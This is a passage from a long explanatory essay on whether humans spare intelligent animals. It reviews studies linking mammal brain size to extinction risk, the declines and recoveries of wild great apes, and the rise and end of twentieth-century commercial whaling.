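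A later finding casts some doubt even on the 14%. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammal species and found that the usual formula predicts too big a brain for very large animals, because brain size rises about 44% more slowly with body weight among the largest mammals than among the smallest. A very large animal with an ordinary brain for its weight therefore looks small-brained. The extinct species in the 2022 comparison weighed up to 11 tonnes and the living ones up to about 3.9 tonnes, so some of the gap could come from the formula. Repeating the 2022 comparison with a curved relationship between brain size and body weight would show how much.

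### Living mammals show the opposite pattern

In *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016), the biologist Eric Abelson compared species' relative brain size with their extinction risk on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List. He reported that living species with larger relative brains were more likely to be endangered, and that the link was strongest among small species. According to *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016), the data came from more than 1,650 museum specimens of 160 species in the Americas, plus a second set of over 600 species worldwide.

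Four years earlier, Abelson had reported the reverse. *Relative brain size as a predictor for mammalian extinction vulnerability* (Abelson 2012) gave a preliminary result for just over 160 American species, in which those with larger relative brain size were less likely to be endangered. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*, covering the same project, gave the sample as 147 North American species and reported the advantage only in those under about 10 kg. Small mammals therefore benefited most from larger brains in the earlier work but suffered most in the later study. Because the result reversed between two samples of similar size, it probably depends a good deal on the choice of species and method.

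Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, examined 474 living species and, like Abelson, found that larger brains go with higher extinction risk. But they criticised Abelson for leaving out other traits linked to both brain size and risk, such as how fast a species breeds. They tested whether a large brain is dangerous in itself or only because of the traits that come with it.

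### How a large brain could put a species at risk

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues used path analysis, in which researchers draw arrows between traits to show which might influence which, then check whether the data fit the drawing. The best-fitting model works like this:

1. A larger brain, for a given body size, goes with a longer pregnancy, later weaning and smaller litters.
2. A longer pregnancy also goes with later weaning and smaller litters.
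3. A longer pregnancy and later weaning each go with a worse Red List status.
4. Larger bodies go with fewer animals per square kilometre, and that also goes with a worse status.

No arrow runs straight from brain size to extinction risk. (Small litters have no arrow of their own to risk either, although the paper's summary lists them among the costs of a large brain.)

Leaving out a direct arrow from brain size to risk makes a prediction that can be tested. If a large brain matters only because it slows breeding, then species with equally long pregnancies, equally late weaning and equally dense populations should face about the same risk, whatever their brain size. Data from the 474 species fitted that prediction. Models in which body size, rather than brain size, set the pace of breeding fitted far worse.

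Researchers calculate the size of an indirect effect by multiplying the effects along its arrows. With invented numbers, if one more unit of brain size went with 0.5 more units of pregnancy length, and one more unit of pregnancy length went with 0.2 more units of risk, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The arrows are assumptions about cause, and a good fit to the data can't prove them. But in an experiment, guppies bred for larger brains produced 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones, which supports the idea that larger brains have drawbacks.

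Slow breeding matters most in species that people hunt, because slow breeders can't replace the animals that hunters kill. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues looked separately at 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, and again found that longer pregnancies and later weaning went with greater risk. Brain size had no detectable additional effect.

Primates were the exception. Among 94 primate species, having a larger brain was associated with higher risk even after the model accounted for breeding and population density. The model doesn't show why, but the pattern conflicts with the expectation that people will treat their most intelligent primate relatives less harshly.

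A newer study of 314 species, *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026), also found that mammals with larger brains tended to be at higher risk of extinction. The Red List was also more likely to list farming, urban development or hunting as a threat to them. Asanbe suggests that hunters and wildlife traders often target large-brained species. But the study used brain weight instead of relative brain size, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a big brain from that of a big body. It also counted a threat as present even if it was mild.

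### Why the studies disagree

The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Abelson's other study, which covered 224 species of fossil carnivores from between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period, except among the largest tenth of species, where brain size made little difference.

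*Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible reason for the conflict, that some studies include extinct species and others don't. The team listed 210 species, 11 of them now extinct, that would live in 64 tropical forests today if humans had not interfered over the last 130,000 years. They then checked which species still live in each region, usually a country. Species with smaller brains were more likely to have disappeared when the analysis included all 210, but brain size no longer clearly predicted disappearance once the 11 extinct species were removed.

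The other studies divide along the same line:

| Study | Species compared | Extinct species counted? | Larger brains went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin | 224 carnivores | Yes | Lower risk, except in the largest |
| Dembitzer and colleagues | 341 mammals | Yes | Lower risk |
| Schowanek and colleagues, full list | 210 forest mammals | Yes | Lower risk |
| Schowanek and colleagues, survivors only | 199 forest mammals | No | No clear difference |
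| *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* | Several hundred mammals | No | Higher risk |
| Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues | 474 mammals | No | Higher risk, through slow breeding |
| Asanbe | 314 Nigerian mammals | No | Higher risk |

Leaving out extinct species can reverse a result, as a made-up example shows. Suppose early hunters wipe out 60 of 100 small-brained species and 20 of 100 large-brained ones. The 40 small-brained survivors breed fast or live where few people go, so only 4 of them (10%) are endangered today. Of the 80 large-brained survivors, 16 (20%) are endangered. A biologist who studies only living species will find that large brains double the risk. One who also counts extinct species will find that 64 of the small-brained species are extinct or endangered, compared with 36 of the large-brained ones.

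In the tropical forest data, though, removing the extinct species eliminated the advantage of a large brain but didn't turn it into a disadvantage. Something else must explain why large-brained mammals do worse in the other studies of living species, and slow breeding is the best-supported explanation. The forest study is also not fully independent, because it used some of Dembitzer and colleagues' brain measurements and assumed the same straight-line relationship that Venditti and colleagues reject.

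Abelson's explanation is that the threats have changed. A clever animal can learn to avoid a hunter with a spear or find a new waterhole in a drought, but ScienceAlert quotes Abelson as saying there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals when people bulldoze their forest. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues had only 40 species that were losing habitat but not being hunted, and only 11 of those were threatened, so the researchers could not tell whether brain size mattered in that group.

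The studies also measure different outcomes. Extinction is permanent, whereas a species' Red List status can improve when people protect it. Abelson suggested that many large North American mammals no longer count as endangered because they have either already died out or recovered under protection. A large species that people nearly exterminated and then protected can therefore appear in the data as one that was never in much danger.

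### Surviving by cleverness is not being spared

Every explanation so far concerns what the animal does or how fast it breeds. Large-brained mammals may have remembered where to find water, learned to fear people or coped better with a changing climate, but they may also have recovered more slowly from losses. All of this would be the same if people were trying to kill every animal they saw. This is especially clear in the carnivore study, which covers 40 million years, nearly all of them before there were humans who could show restraint.

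Birds provide a simpler test. Anders Pape Møller and Johannes Erritzøe used a Danish taxidermist's records of nearly 4,000 birds, about 300 of which hunters had shot. Scientific American reports that the shot birds had brains about 5% smaller than the others, after adjusting for species, age, sex and body size. Their livers and hearts were no different. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* found a similar pattern on the roads, where the share of birds killed by traffic fell from 60% to zero as relative brain size rose. The effect is subtle within species, and in some species the birds that cars hit had the larger brains. The overall pattern probably arises because birds with larger brains are better at getting out of the way, since drivers' mercy towards intelligent birds can't plausibly explain it. The same explanation works for the shot birds, without assuming that hunters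 let the clever ones go.

The higher risk among living large-brained mammals doesn't disprove that people spare intelligent animals, either. People might protect some clever species and trap others for sale, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The forest study comes closest to showing human protection. In its most recent and local comparison, large, long-lived species were *more* likely to persist than small, short-lived ones. Schowanek and colleagues suspect that this is because 56 of their 64 sites lay partly or wholly inside protected areas. Governments may also have put reserves where large animals still lived. Brain size made no clear difference to which species persisted.

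To test whether people spare more intelligent animals, researchers would need records of what people did when they had a choice. Hunting records would need to show how often hunters met each species, how often they chose not to shoot, and what the animal would have been worth to them. The Danish records list dead birds but not the ones a hunter saw and left alone. Habitat records would need to show how much land people gave up for a species and what they could have earned from it. Researchers could then compare species that match in size, breeding rate, range and market value but differ in tested intelligence. They would also have to account for looks, since people may protect an animal because it is appealing. The most useful records would come from places where protecting an animal meant giving up valuable meat or land, because sparing it elsewhere required no sacrifice.

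## What has happened to wild great apes?

Wild great apes are a good test of human restraint because people often want the forests the apes live in and, in many places, their meat. All seven species survive: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two species of gorilla and three of orangutan. Their numbers are generally falling, with the small exception of mountain gorillas, which are increasing.

### How many are left

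The Red List classifies chimpanzees and bonobos as Endangered and the other five great ape species as Critically Endangered, which is one step worse. *Human-Borne Pathogens* (2022), a review of the diseases apes catch from people, estimates that the number of chimpanzees has fallen from about a million at the start of the 20th century to between 172,000 and 300,000 today. Chimpanzees have disappeared from four of the 25 countries where they used to live. Western gorillas are the most numerous of the other great apes, at around 360,000 according to *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* (2023).

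The newest orangutan figures come from an Indonesian government survey of 2021–2023, described in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cites a modelling study that estimated Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years.

| Species | Red List status | Numbers and trend |
|---|---|---|
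| Chimpanzee | Endangered | 172,000–300,000, falling |
| Bonobo | Endangered | Total uncertain, falling |
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | About 360,000, falling |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically Endangered | About 7,900; one subspecies falling, the other rising |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | More than 100,000 lost in 16 years |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | 11,694, down nearly 20% since 2011 |
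| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | 716 before a cyclone in 2025, falling |

Most of these numbers are much less certain than they look. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* gives estimates for the four chimpanzee subspecies that add up to between 380,000 and 458,000. That range does not overlap with the global figure in the table.

The uncertainty comes largely from the method. Apes are hard to see in thick forest, so survey teams usually walk straight lines and count the nests in which apes sleep. They then convert nests to animals:

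apes per km² = nests per km² ÷ (nests each ape builds per day × days a nest lasts)

A team that finds 20 gorilla nests per km² would estimate about 0.19 gorillas per km² if each gorilla builds one nest a day and nests last 106 days. If nests in that forest last only 53 days, the same count means twice as many gorillas. Measuring how fast nests rot is slow and expensive, so teams often borrow the figure from another forest. Teams can instead count mountain gorillas group by group because their range is small enough, as Berggorilla's *Gorilla Numbers* explains.

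### A decline in detail

Grauer's gorilla, the world's largest primate, is a subspecies of the eastern gorilla and lives only in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Surveys in 1994–95 estimated its population at 16,900. Civil war began in 1996, and armed groups took over many of the region's small mines. In *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016) measured the gorillas' decline since then in three ways.

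Teams repeated the 1994 nest surveys in the lowland part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the gorillas' stronghold. The estimate for the same sectors fell from 6,823 gorillas to 913, a loss of 87%.

Second, they compared the number of nests per kilometre walked at ten sites. The number fell by at least 82% at six sites and by 5 to 10% at three others, and rose only in the park's highland sector.

The third step was to estimate the gorilla population across the whole range. The team had planned to search 120 randomly chosen squares, each 5 km across, but fighting kept them out of all but 40. They added records from park rangers and local patrols, which brought the total to 1,061 squares, and used a statistical model to estimate where gorillas were likely to live. The model allowed for missed signs, since the chance of detecting gorillas in a suitable place was only about 11%. The estimated range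 was 19,700 km². At an average of 0.193 gorillas per km², that implies about 3,800 animals, 77% fewer than in 1994–95. The 95% confidence interval was 1,280 to 9,050.

Later surveys reached forests that had been too dangerous to enter, and in 2021 the same research group raised its estimate to 6,800. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *New study suggests there may be more Grauer's gorillas than previously estimated* says that the population had not grown. The new figure is within the range of the earlier estimate and still means a fall of about 60% in roughly 20 years.

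Lost forest explains only part of the decline. In Kahuzi-Biega and the neighbouring Punia reserve, the area that gorillas occupy shrank by 29.5% after 1994. If 100 gorillas had been spread evenly over the original area, that shrinkage would have removed about 30 of them. An 87% fall in numbers would remove 87, so about two-thirds of the loss happened in places where some gorillas still live. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different areas and the 2021 revision would probably change them. Hunters can also kill all the gorillas in a forest that is still standing, so the share lost outside cleared forest may be higher than two-thirds.

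Western chimpanzees, a subspecies, also declined more in number than in range. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (2026), their population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, while their range shrank by 20%. A range map can therefore change fairly little while an ape species loses most of its members.

### What people wanted when they killed apes

**Clearing forest.** Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* attributes the loss mainly to plantations, and much less to logging in natural forest. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* (2012) found that 78% of the Bornean orangutan's range lay outside protected areas. The planters wanted land, often for palm oil, which industry and government promoted as a way out of poverty. They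 didn't need to wish orangutans harm. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* notes that orangutans can live in patches of forest within plantations if people don't kill them, so planters could have avoided some of the deaths without giving up the plantations.

**Hunting for meat.** People kill several thousand Bornean orangutans a year and eat about half of them. Over 16 years that comes to tens of thousands of deaths, a substantial part of the island's orangutan losses. Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas at the 70 sites described in *The APES Atlas* (Ordaz-Nemeth and Mizero Bazina, 2026). Hunters intend to kill individual apes, but they gain nothing from a species' extinction, which would end their supply of its meat.

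Living in groups makes gorillas easier to hunt, even though social life is a reason for restraint under the sparing argument. Plumptre and colleagues explain that miners and militias prize gorillas for their size, and that people with guns kill them fairly easily because they move in groups on the ground.

**Protecting crops.** Orangutans that lose their forest often turn up in farmers' fields, where farmers sometimes injure or kill them. In Indonesian Borneo, these killings are more common near land newly cleared for plantations. Of all the people who harm apes, these farmers come closest to wanting them gone, but they want orangutans out of their fields, and they can want that without caring whether orangutans survive elsewhere.

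**Mining and roads.** A mine may occupy little land and still empty the surrounding forest of animals, because miners far from any village hunt for food. Roads let hunters and loggers into forests that were previously hard to reach. More than 10% of western chimpanzees live in areas set aside for large infrastructure projects. The people who plan a road usually don't shoot the apes along it, so no one person has to decide that the road is worth the apes' lives.

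**Disease.** Apes are similar enough to humans to catch many of our illnesses, and tourists and researchers are among the people most likely to carry them close to wild apes. allAfrica's *Gorilla Tourism At Risk As Report Urges Stricter Tracking Rules* (2026) reports that an assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda found gaps in how parks enforce visitor rules. Some epidemics do not come from people. *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of a Mortality Event* describes repeated mass deaths of apes in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, for which Ebola is a suspected but usually unconfirmed cause.

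Hunters who supply the pet trade nearly always have to kill a mother orangutan to take her infant. Buyers want a live orangutan, presumably because they find orangutans appealing, and their money pays for the killing.

In most of these causes, people wanted something else and accepted the apes' deaths or never thought about them. None of the causes depends on anyone wanting an ape species to decline. Killing apes is illegal across much of their range, but *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* notes that orangutans in Indonesian Borneo have declined alarmingly despite legal protection and cultural limits on hunting.

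### The mountain gorilla's recovery

Mountain gorillas, the other subspecies of eastern gorilla, live in two small areas: the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the Bwindi forest in Uganda. The Virunga population fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981. It then rose to 320 in 1989 and 380 in 2003.

The latest complete total for both areas is 1,063, from censuses in 2015 and 2018. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) compares this with "about 300 in 1990". That exaggerates the recovery, since the Virungas alone had 320 gorillas in 1989. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) puts the total in the 1980s at just under 620. A Ugandan official said in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*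 (2026) that early results from a new census suggest numbers have grown again.

Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, worked out which kind of protection led to the recovery. Rangers patrolled the whole Virunga area and removed snares. Some gorilla groups had been accustomed to people for research or tourism. A team now also guards each of these groups all day, and vets treat animals with life-threatening injuries or illnesses.

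Between 1967 and 2008, gorilla groups with extra care grew by 4.1% a year, while those with only ordinary protection shrank by 0.7% a year, after adjusting for gorillas that moved between groups. At those rates, the first population would double in about 17 years and the second would halve in about 99. Ordinary protection probably prevented a collapse, but it wasn't enough for the groups to grow.

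Gorillas were not assigned to the two kinds of care at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the gap. Robbins and colleagues found no sign that food supply or group size explained it, and simulations showed that chance could explain very little of it. They estimate that veterinary care accounts for up to 40% of the gap, assuming every treated gorilla would otherwise have died. Most of the rest probably came from better protection against poachers.

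This care takes a great deal of labour. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 km², over 20 times the global average. Across 450 km², that is at least 225 people, or about three for every five gorillas. Tourism pays for much of this work. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. That is roughly $21,000 in income for each of the 380 gorillas in the 2003 census, which included those in neighbouring countries. Villages near the parks receive a share of tourist revenue, which Ugandan officials say makes people less likely to see gorillas as a threat.

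Income from tourism depends on peace. When war kept tourists away, donations from conservation charities became critical. Militias shot 15 of the 26 gorillas that people killed in the closely guarded groups during the study. In the highland sector of Kahuzi-Biega, where tourists also visit Grauer's gorillas, half the population disappeared in the 1990s when fighting disrupted patrols. The population recovered after protection improved and tourism resumed. More than 150 park rangers died in eastern Congo in the two decades before Plumptre and colleagues published their study.

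Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species, and there is no reason to think one is much cleverer than the other. Yet the mountain gorilla population has grown, while Grauer's gorillas have lost more than half their numbers. Guards, tourists and the local course of the war can explain that difference, but intelligence can't. The mountain gorillas' recovery is good evidence that people value apes, because tourists pay to see them and donors kept paying when there were no tourists. The contrast also shows that valuing apes does little for them where nobody can protect them from day to day.

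### The Tapanuli orangutan

Scientists identified the Tapanuli orangutan as a separate species only in 2017. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) reports that nearly all Tapanuli orangutans live in Batang Toru, a forest in northern Sumatra, and that in September 2025 researchers confirmed a second population about 32 km away.

Two months later, Cyclone Senyar set off tens of thousands of landslides in Batang Toru. Researchers used satellite images to map about 8,300 hectares of damaged forest. From the map and the number of orangutans thought to live there, they estimated that 58 had died, about 7% of the species, according to Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* (2026). The researchers linked the storm's severity to climate change, so people who burned fuel on other continents and had never heard of the animal may be partly to blame.

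People are also clearing the forest directly. Small farms and logging cause about 70% of the direct loss, and a hydropower plant and a gold mine are taking land within the orangutans' range. Hanung's *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* reported in October 2026 that businesses were still breaking up the habitat. Indonesia's forestry ministry has promised more habitat protection and better law enforcement.

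Indonesian officials know to within a few hundred how many orangutans are left, and the companies and farmers in Batang Toru can find out, unlike the hunters who killed the last mastodons. The species can still die out if the people behind each farm, mine or dam value it more than avoiding a slightly higher risk of extinction for the orangutans.

### How far people have spared the apes

Scores on the four levels of sparing differ from one kind of ape to another.

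| | Species survives | Numbers hold | Individuals treated well | Run their own lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | Yes | Yes, rising from a low point | Mostly | Partly, under guard in small parks |
| Grauer's gorillas | Yes | No, except in a few places | Often not | Mostly, where people leave them alone |
| Tapanuli orangutans | Yes, narrowly | No | Mixed | Mostly, in forest that people are clearing |
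| Other great apes | Yes | No | Often not | Mostly, in forest that people control |

(These scores cover wild apes only, not those in zoos or laboratories.)

Mountain gorillas score well for numbers and treatment, but the human care behind those scores reduces their independence somewhat. The groups that people watch all day grow fastest. Their forest parks are surrounded by some of the densest farming populations in the world, so the gorillas have very little room to spread. Gorillas deep in unguarded forest have more control over their lives, but they have no vet to free them from snares.

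Musk's claim that people have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees is right that the species survives, and many governments spend money to protect apes. Protection has helped mountain gorillas and also some Grauer's gorillas, whose numbers in community-run forests have held steady through years of war. But the claim leaves out the loss of some 700,000 or more chimpanzees since 1900, if the estimates are right. It also attributes survival to human choice, when apes have often survived more because they live far from people. Plumptre and colleagues found that the remaining Grauer's gorillas live mainly in high forest far from clearings, "effectively places people tend not to be."

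Mountain gorillas are the clearest case of people choosing to save apes and spending heavily to do it. They make up fewer than one in 500 of the world's wild great apes, on current estimates.

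## What brought whales and other hunted animals close to extinction, and what stopped it?

Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the 20th century, and then almost every country gave up commercial whaling. This change is good evidence for the sparing argument if people stopped because they had come to admire whales, but much weaker evidence if they stopped because few whales worth catching were left.

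### How whalers reached each species

For centuries, whalers in rowing boats with hand-thrown harpoons could catch only the slower species, such as right whales, bowheads, humpbacks and sperm whales. *A Whale of a Deception*, by Clapham and Ivashchenko, describes the inventions that changed this. Steam engines let whalers chase the faster blue and fin whales, the two largest species, and explosive harpoons killed them from a distance. Compressed air pumped into the carcasses kept them afloat.

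The last large untouched whale populations were in the Southern Ocean. Whalers set up a station on the island of South Georgia in 1904 and had killed more than 18,000 humpbacks there by 1915 (Clapham 2016, *Managing Leviathan*). From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern could process whales at sea, so whalers no longer needed a harbour. One of these ships could handle more whales in a day than a 19th-century New England crew caught on a five-year voyage.

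Whalers moved from one species to the next as each became scarce. The table uses official catch figures reproduced in channel6.dk's *Whaling statistics*. These figures leave out whales that crews killed secretly.

| Season | Blue | Fin | Humpback | Sei | Sperm | All large whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1910 | 316 | 1,303 | 5,960 | 801 | 43 | 12,301 |
| Around 1949 | 7,781 | 21,708 | 3,395 | 1,837 | 8,901 | 43,814 |
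| 1958–59 | 1,442 | 30,942 | 5,055 | 5,539 | 21,298 | 64,489 |
| 1977–78 | 0 | 650 | Very few | 634 | 10,274 | 12,720 |

(The totals include other and unidentified species. The last row leaves out about 5,700 minke whales, the smallest species that whalers hunted in large numbers.)

Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, and in 1977–78 they made up more than half of the catch, even counting minkes. In *Emptying the oceans*, Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) count 761,523 sperm whales killed over the twentieth century, more than any other species except fin whales, at 874,068.

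Commercial extinction is the point at which a hunted species is too rare to hunt profitably, though some animals remain. Hunters who can live on more common prey may still kill the survivors, as with the giant mammals of prehistory. *Opportunistic exploitation*, by Branch, Lobo and Purcell, describes this danger. For example, the hunt for fin whales paid for the ships, and crews also harpooned any blue whales they met.

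Rand (2026), in *Modeling population status and demographic rates of baleen whales*, estimates that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 206,000 before whaling to 418 in 1973, about one five-hundredth of the original population. The 1973 figure could be anywhere from 147 to 1,099.

### Why the quotas failed

In 1946 fifteen whaling nations signed a treaty that set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to limit catches. The treaty's preamble, quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary* (2016), described whale stocks as "great natural resources" to safeguard for future generations. The aim was to conserve enough whales to keep hunting them, but the IWC failed to do even that. Whalers killed almost 614,000 whales in the 1950s and more than 700,000 in the 1960s.

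Whaling companies had spent heavily on ships and needed large catches to pay for them. Nobody could count whales precisely, and Clapham describes how whaling nations used this uncertainty to resist lower quotas. Any member of the International Whaling Commission could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting to it. Until the early 1970s, the Antarctic quota was a single total in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales. Killing one of the last blue whales therefore used up no more of the quota than killing two of the more common fin whales.

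A proposal to put independent observers on whaling ships was made in 1955 but did not pass until 1972. The Soviet Union was one of its main opponents because its fleets were underreporting their catches, which became public in 1993. Soviet fleets had killed about 534,000 whales since the late 1940s and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports, by Rocha and colleagues' count. They reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere when they had killed more than 48,000. In the North Pacific they killed 762 right whales and reported 11, according to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015). Soviet crews still illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*.

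Some people on the ships objected. Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist with the fleet, complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. The fisheries minister later told him and some colleagues that he would end the illegal whaling if they could say what would replace whale products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, the minister replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

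The minister had a production target to meet and would not be in office when the whales ran out, so he had reason to continue the hunt whether or not he disliked whales or made a profit from them.

### When it pays to kill every whale

Whalers needed whales to hunt in future years, but they killed so many partly because other fleets could take any whale they left alive. Even a single owner with no competitors wouldn't always have looked after the whales, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973).

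Suppose a company owns 1,000 whales and can make $10,000 from each after the cost of catching it. The population grows by 4.5% a year, which is Rand's estimate of the fastest rate for Antarctic blue whales. The company has two choices:

- **Keep the population.** It kills only the 45 whales added each year and earns $450,000 a year for as long as it likes.
- **Kill them all now.** It makes $10 million and puts the money in the bank. At 7% interest, that earns $700,000 a year.

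Killing them all pays better. At 3% interest the bank would pay only $300,000, and the company would do better to keep the whales. In general, with *N* whales that are each worth *p*, the owner gains by killing them all if:

*p* × *N* × interest rate > *p* × *N* × growth rate

The price and the number of whales cancel out, which leaves:

interest rate > growth rate

So a high price doesn't protect a slow-growing animal, but a steadily rising price can. If the price of a whale rose by 3% a year, the whales left in the sea would gain 7.5% a year in value, slightly more than the bank pays in interest.

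The example is simpler than Clark's model, in which a population grows more slowly as it fills its habitat and catching costs can rise as the animals become rare. In that model, hunting a species to extinction is the most profitable choice only if the interest rate is well above the population's fastest possible growth rate and even the last few animals are worth catching. The second condition often fails, because searching an ocean for ten whales is expensive. But it's easier to meet when whalers can cover the cost of the voyage by catching another species.

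Cherfas, who reported on the IWC's meetings, could not understand why whalers were destroying their own business until he read Clark. He sums up the reason as "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea."

Economists have since narrowed the result. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when profits don't rise in proportion to the catch, killing every animal pays only if there are few to begin with. Sinn (1982) changed an assumption about harvesting in a similar model and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive. But Cropper (1988) showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if a species can't recover below some minimum number, an owner who starts with few enough animals gains by killing them all, whatever the interest rate.

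Blue whales may not have met Clark's condition. Rand's growth estimate of 4.5% a year has an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 7.3%. Olson, Kinzey and colleagues (2025), in *Capture-recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate*, identified individual whales from photographs and estimated growth of 10 or 11% a year. At that rate, a sole owner facing 7% interest would have kept the whales. But whales had no sole owner, and the minister in Moscow was not comparing their growth with interest rates. Clark's result matters mainly because it contradicts the common, reassuring belief that anyone who profits from a species has an interest in preserving it.

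### What ended the hunt

People usually attribute the decline of whaling to some mixture of four causes: whales became too scarce, other products replaced whale oil, the public turned against whaling, and governments negotiated a ban. The order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, and *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes a weak oil market and a shrinking American industry in the last three decades of the 19th century. But chemists then learned to harden whale oil into fat for margarine and soap, whaling became cheaper, and in the 20th century demand "returned redoubled" (GeoGarage, 2024). Whalers killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and mid-1962 as in the previous two centuries, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*. The popular claim that petroleum saved the whales is therefore wrong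 about the period when most of them were killed. Cheap vegetable oils did more to protect whales in the 1950s and 1960s, when they undercut the European companies that hunted whales mainly for oil.

By then those companies were also running out of whales. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963, the Netherlands in 1964 and Norway in 1968. The returns at channel6.dk show that the Antarctic factory fleets caught no blue whales and only 2,155 fin whales in the 1967–68 season. More than two-thirds of their catch was sei whales, which are smaller.

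All of this happened before most people had heard a whale sing. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album of underwater recordings, and in 1971 he and Scott McVay described the sounds as long, repeating patterns. The album became hugely popular, and the "Save the Whales" movement used its songs. It can't have led to humpbacks' legal protection, because the IWC had already banned commercial hunting of them by 1966.

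The timing of public opposition fits better with the decline in catches of species that whalers were still hunting. According to channel6.dk, the reported world catch fell from 42,254 in 1969–70 to about 18,400, including minkes, in 1977–78. During those years the United States closed its last whaling station and banned imports of whale products, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to whaling, and Greenpeace activists began steering small boats between whalers and whales. But whales were also still getting scarcer, and the IWC was finally cutting quotas on scientific advice. Public feeling probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell how much from the dates.

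On 23 July 1982 the IWC voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for a moratorium on commercial whaling starting in 1986. Reuters (1982) footage from that day shows crowds outside chanting "Save the Whale" and signing petitions. The ban needed three-quarters of the votes cast and got 78%, so it would have failed if two countries had switched from yes to no.

Eight countries still had whaling industries, and EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* reports that all except Spain voted against the ban. No other country voted against it. Nearly all the countries that voted for it therefore had no whaling industry to lose. Some, such as the United States and Australia, had once hunted whales, and others already opposed whaling when they joined the IWC.

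Schneider and Pearce argue in *Did regulation save the whales?* (2005) that economics saved the whales and the moratorium didn't. This is largely right about blue and fin whales in the Antarctic, where the hunt had collapsed many years before the moratorium, but it doesn't explain what happened to minke whaling. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed 4,969 minkes in the Antarctic in 1985–86, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. The Soviet Union soon stopped, and Japan cut its catch to hundreds a year under a clause that allowed whaling for research. Diplomatic pressure can explain that drop, but scarcity can't, because minkes were still common.

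Public feeling probably helped whales mainly by helping to bring about the ban. Governments without whaling fleets had little material reason to join a whaling commission and vote in it, but they had voters who cared about whales. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022) gives much of the credit for the ban to public anger over cruelty and falling whale numbers. The agency campaigns against whaling, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the voting pattern supports its account.

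### Whales and whaling in 2026

Some whales have recovered well. Mongabay's *Whales still aren't eating all the fish* (2025) reports that most Southern Ocean humpbacks and the gray whales of the eastern Pacific are close to their pre-whaling numbers again. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had fallen from nearly 27,000 to about 450 in the mid-1950s, according to *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*, and have since recovered strongly.

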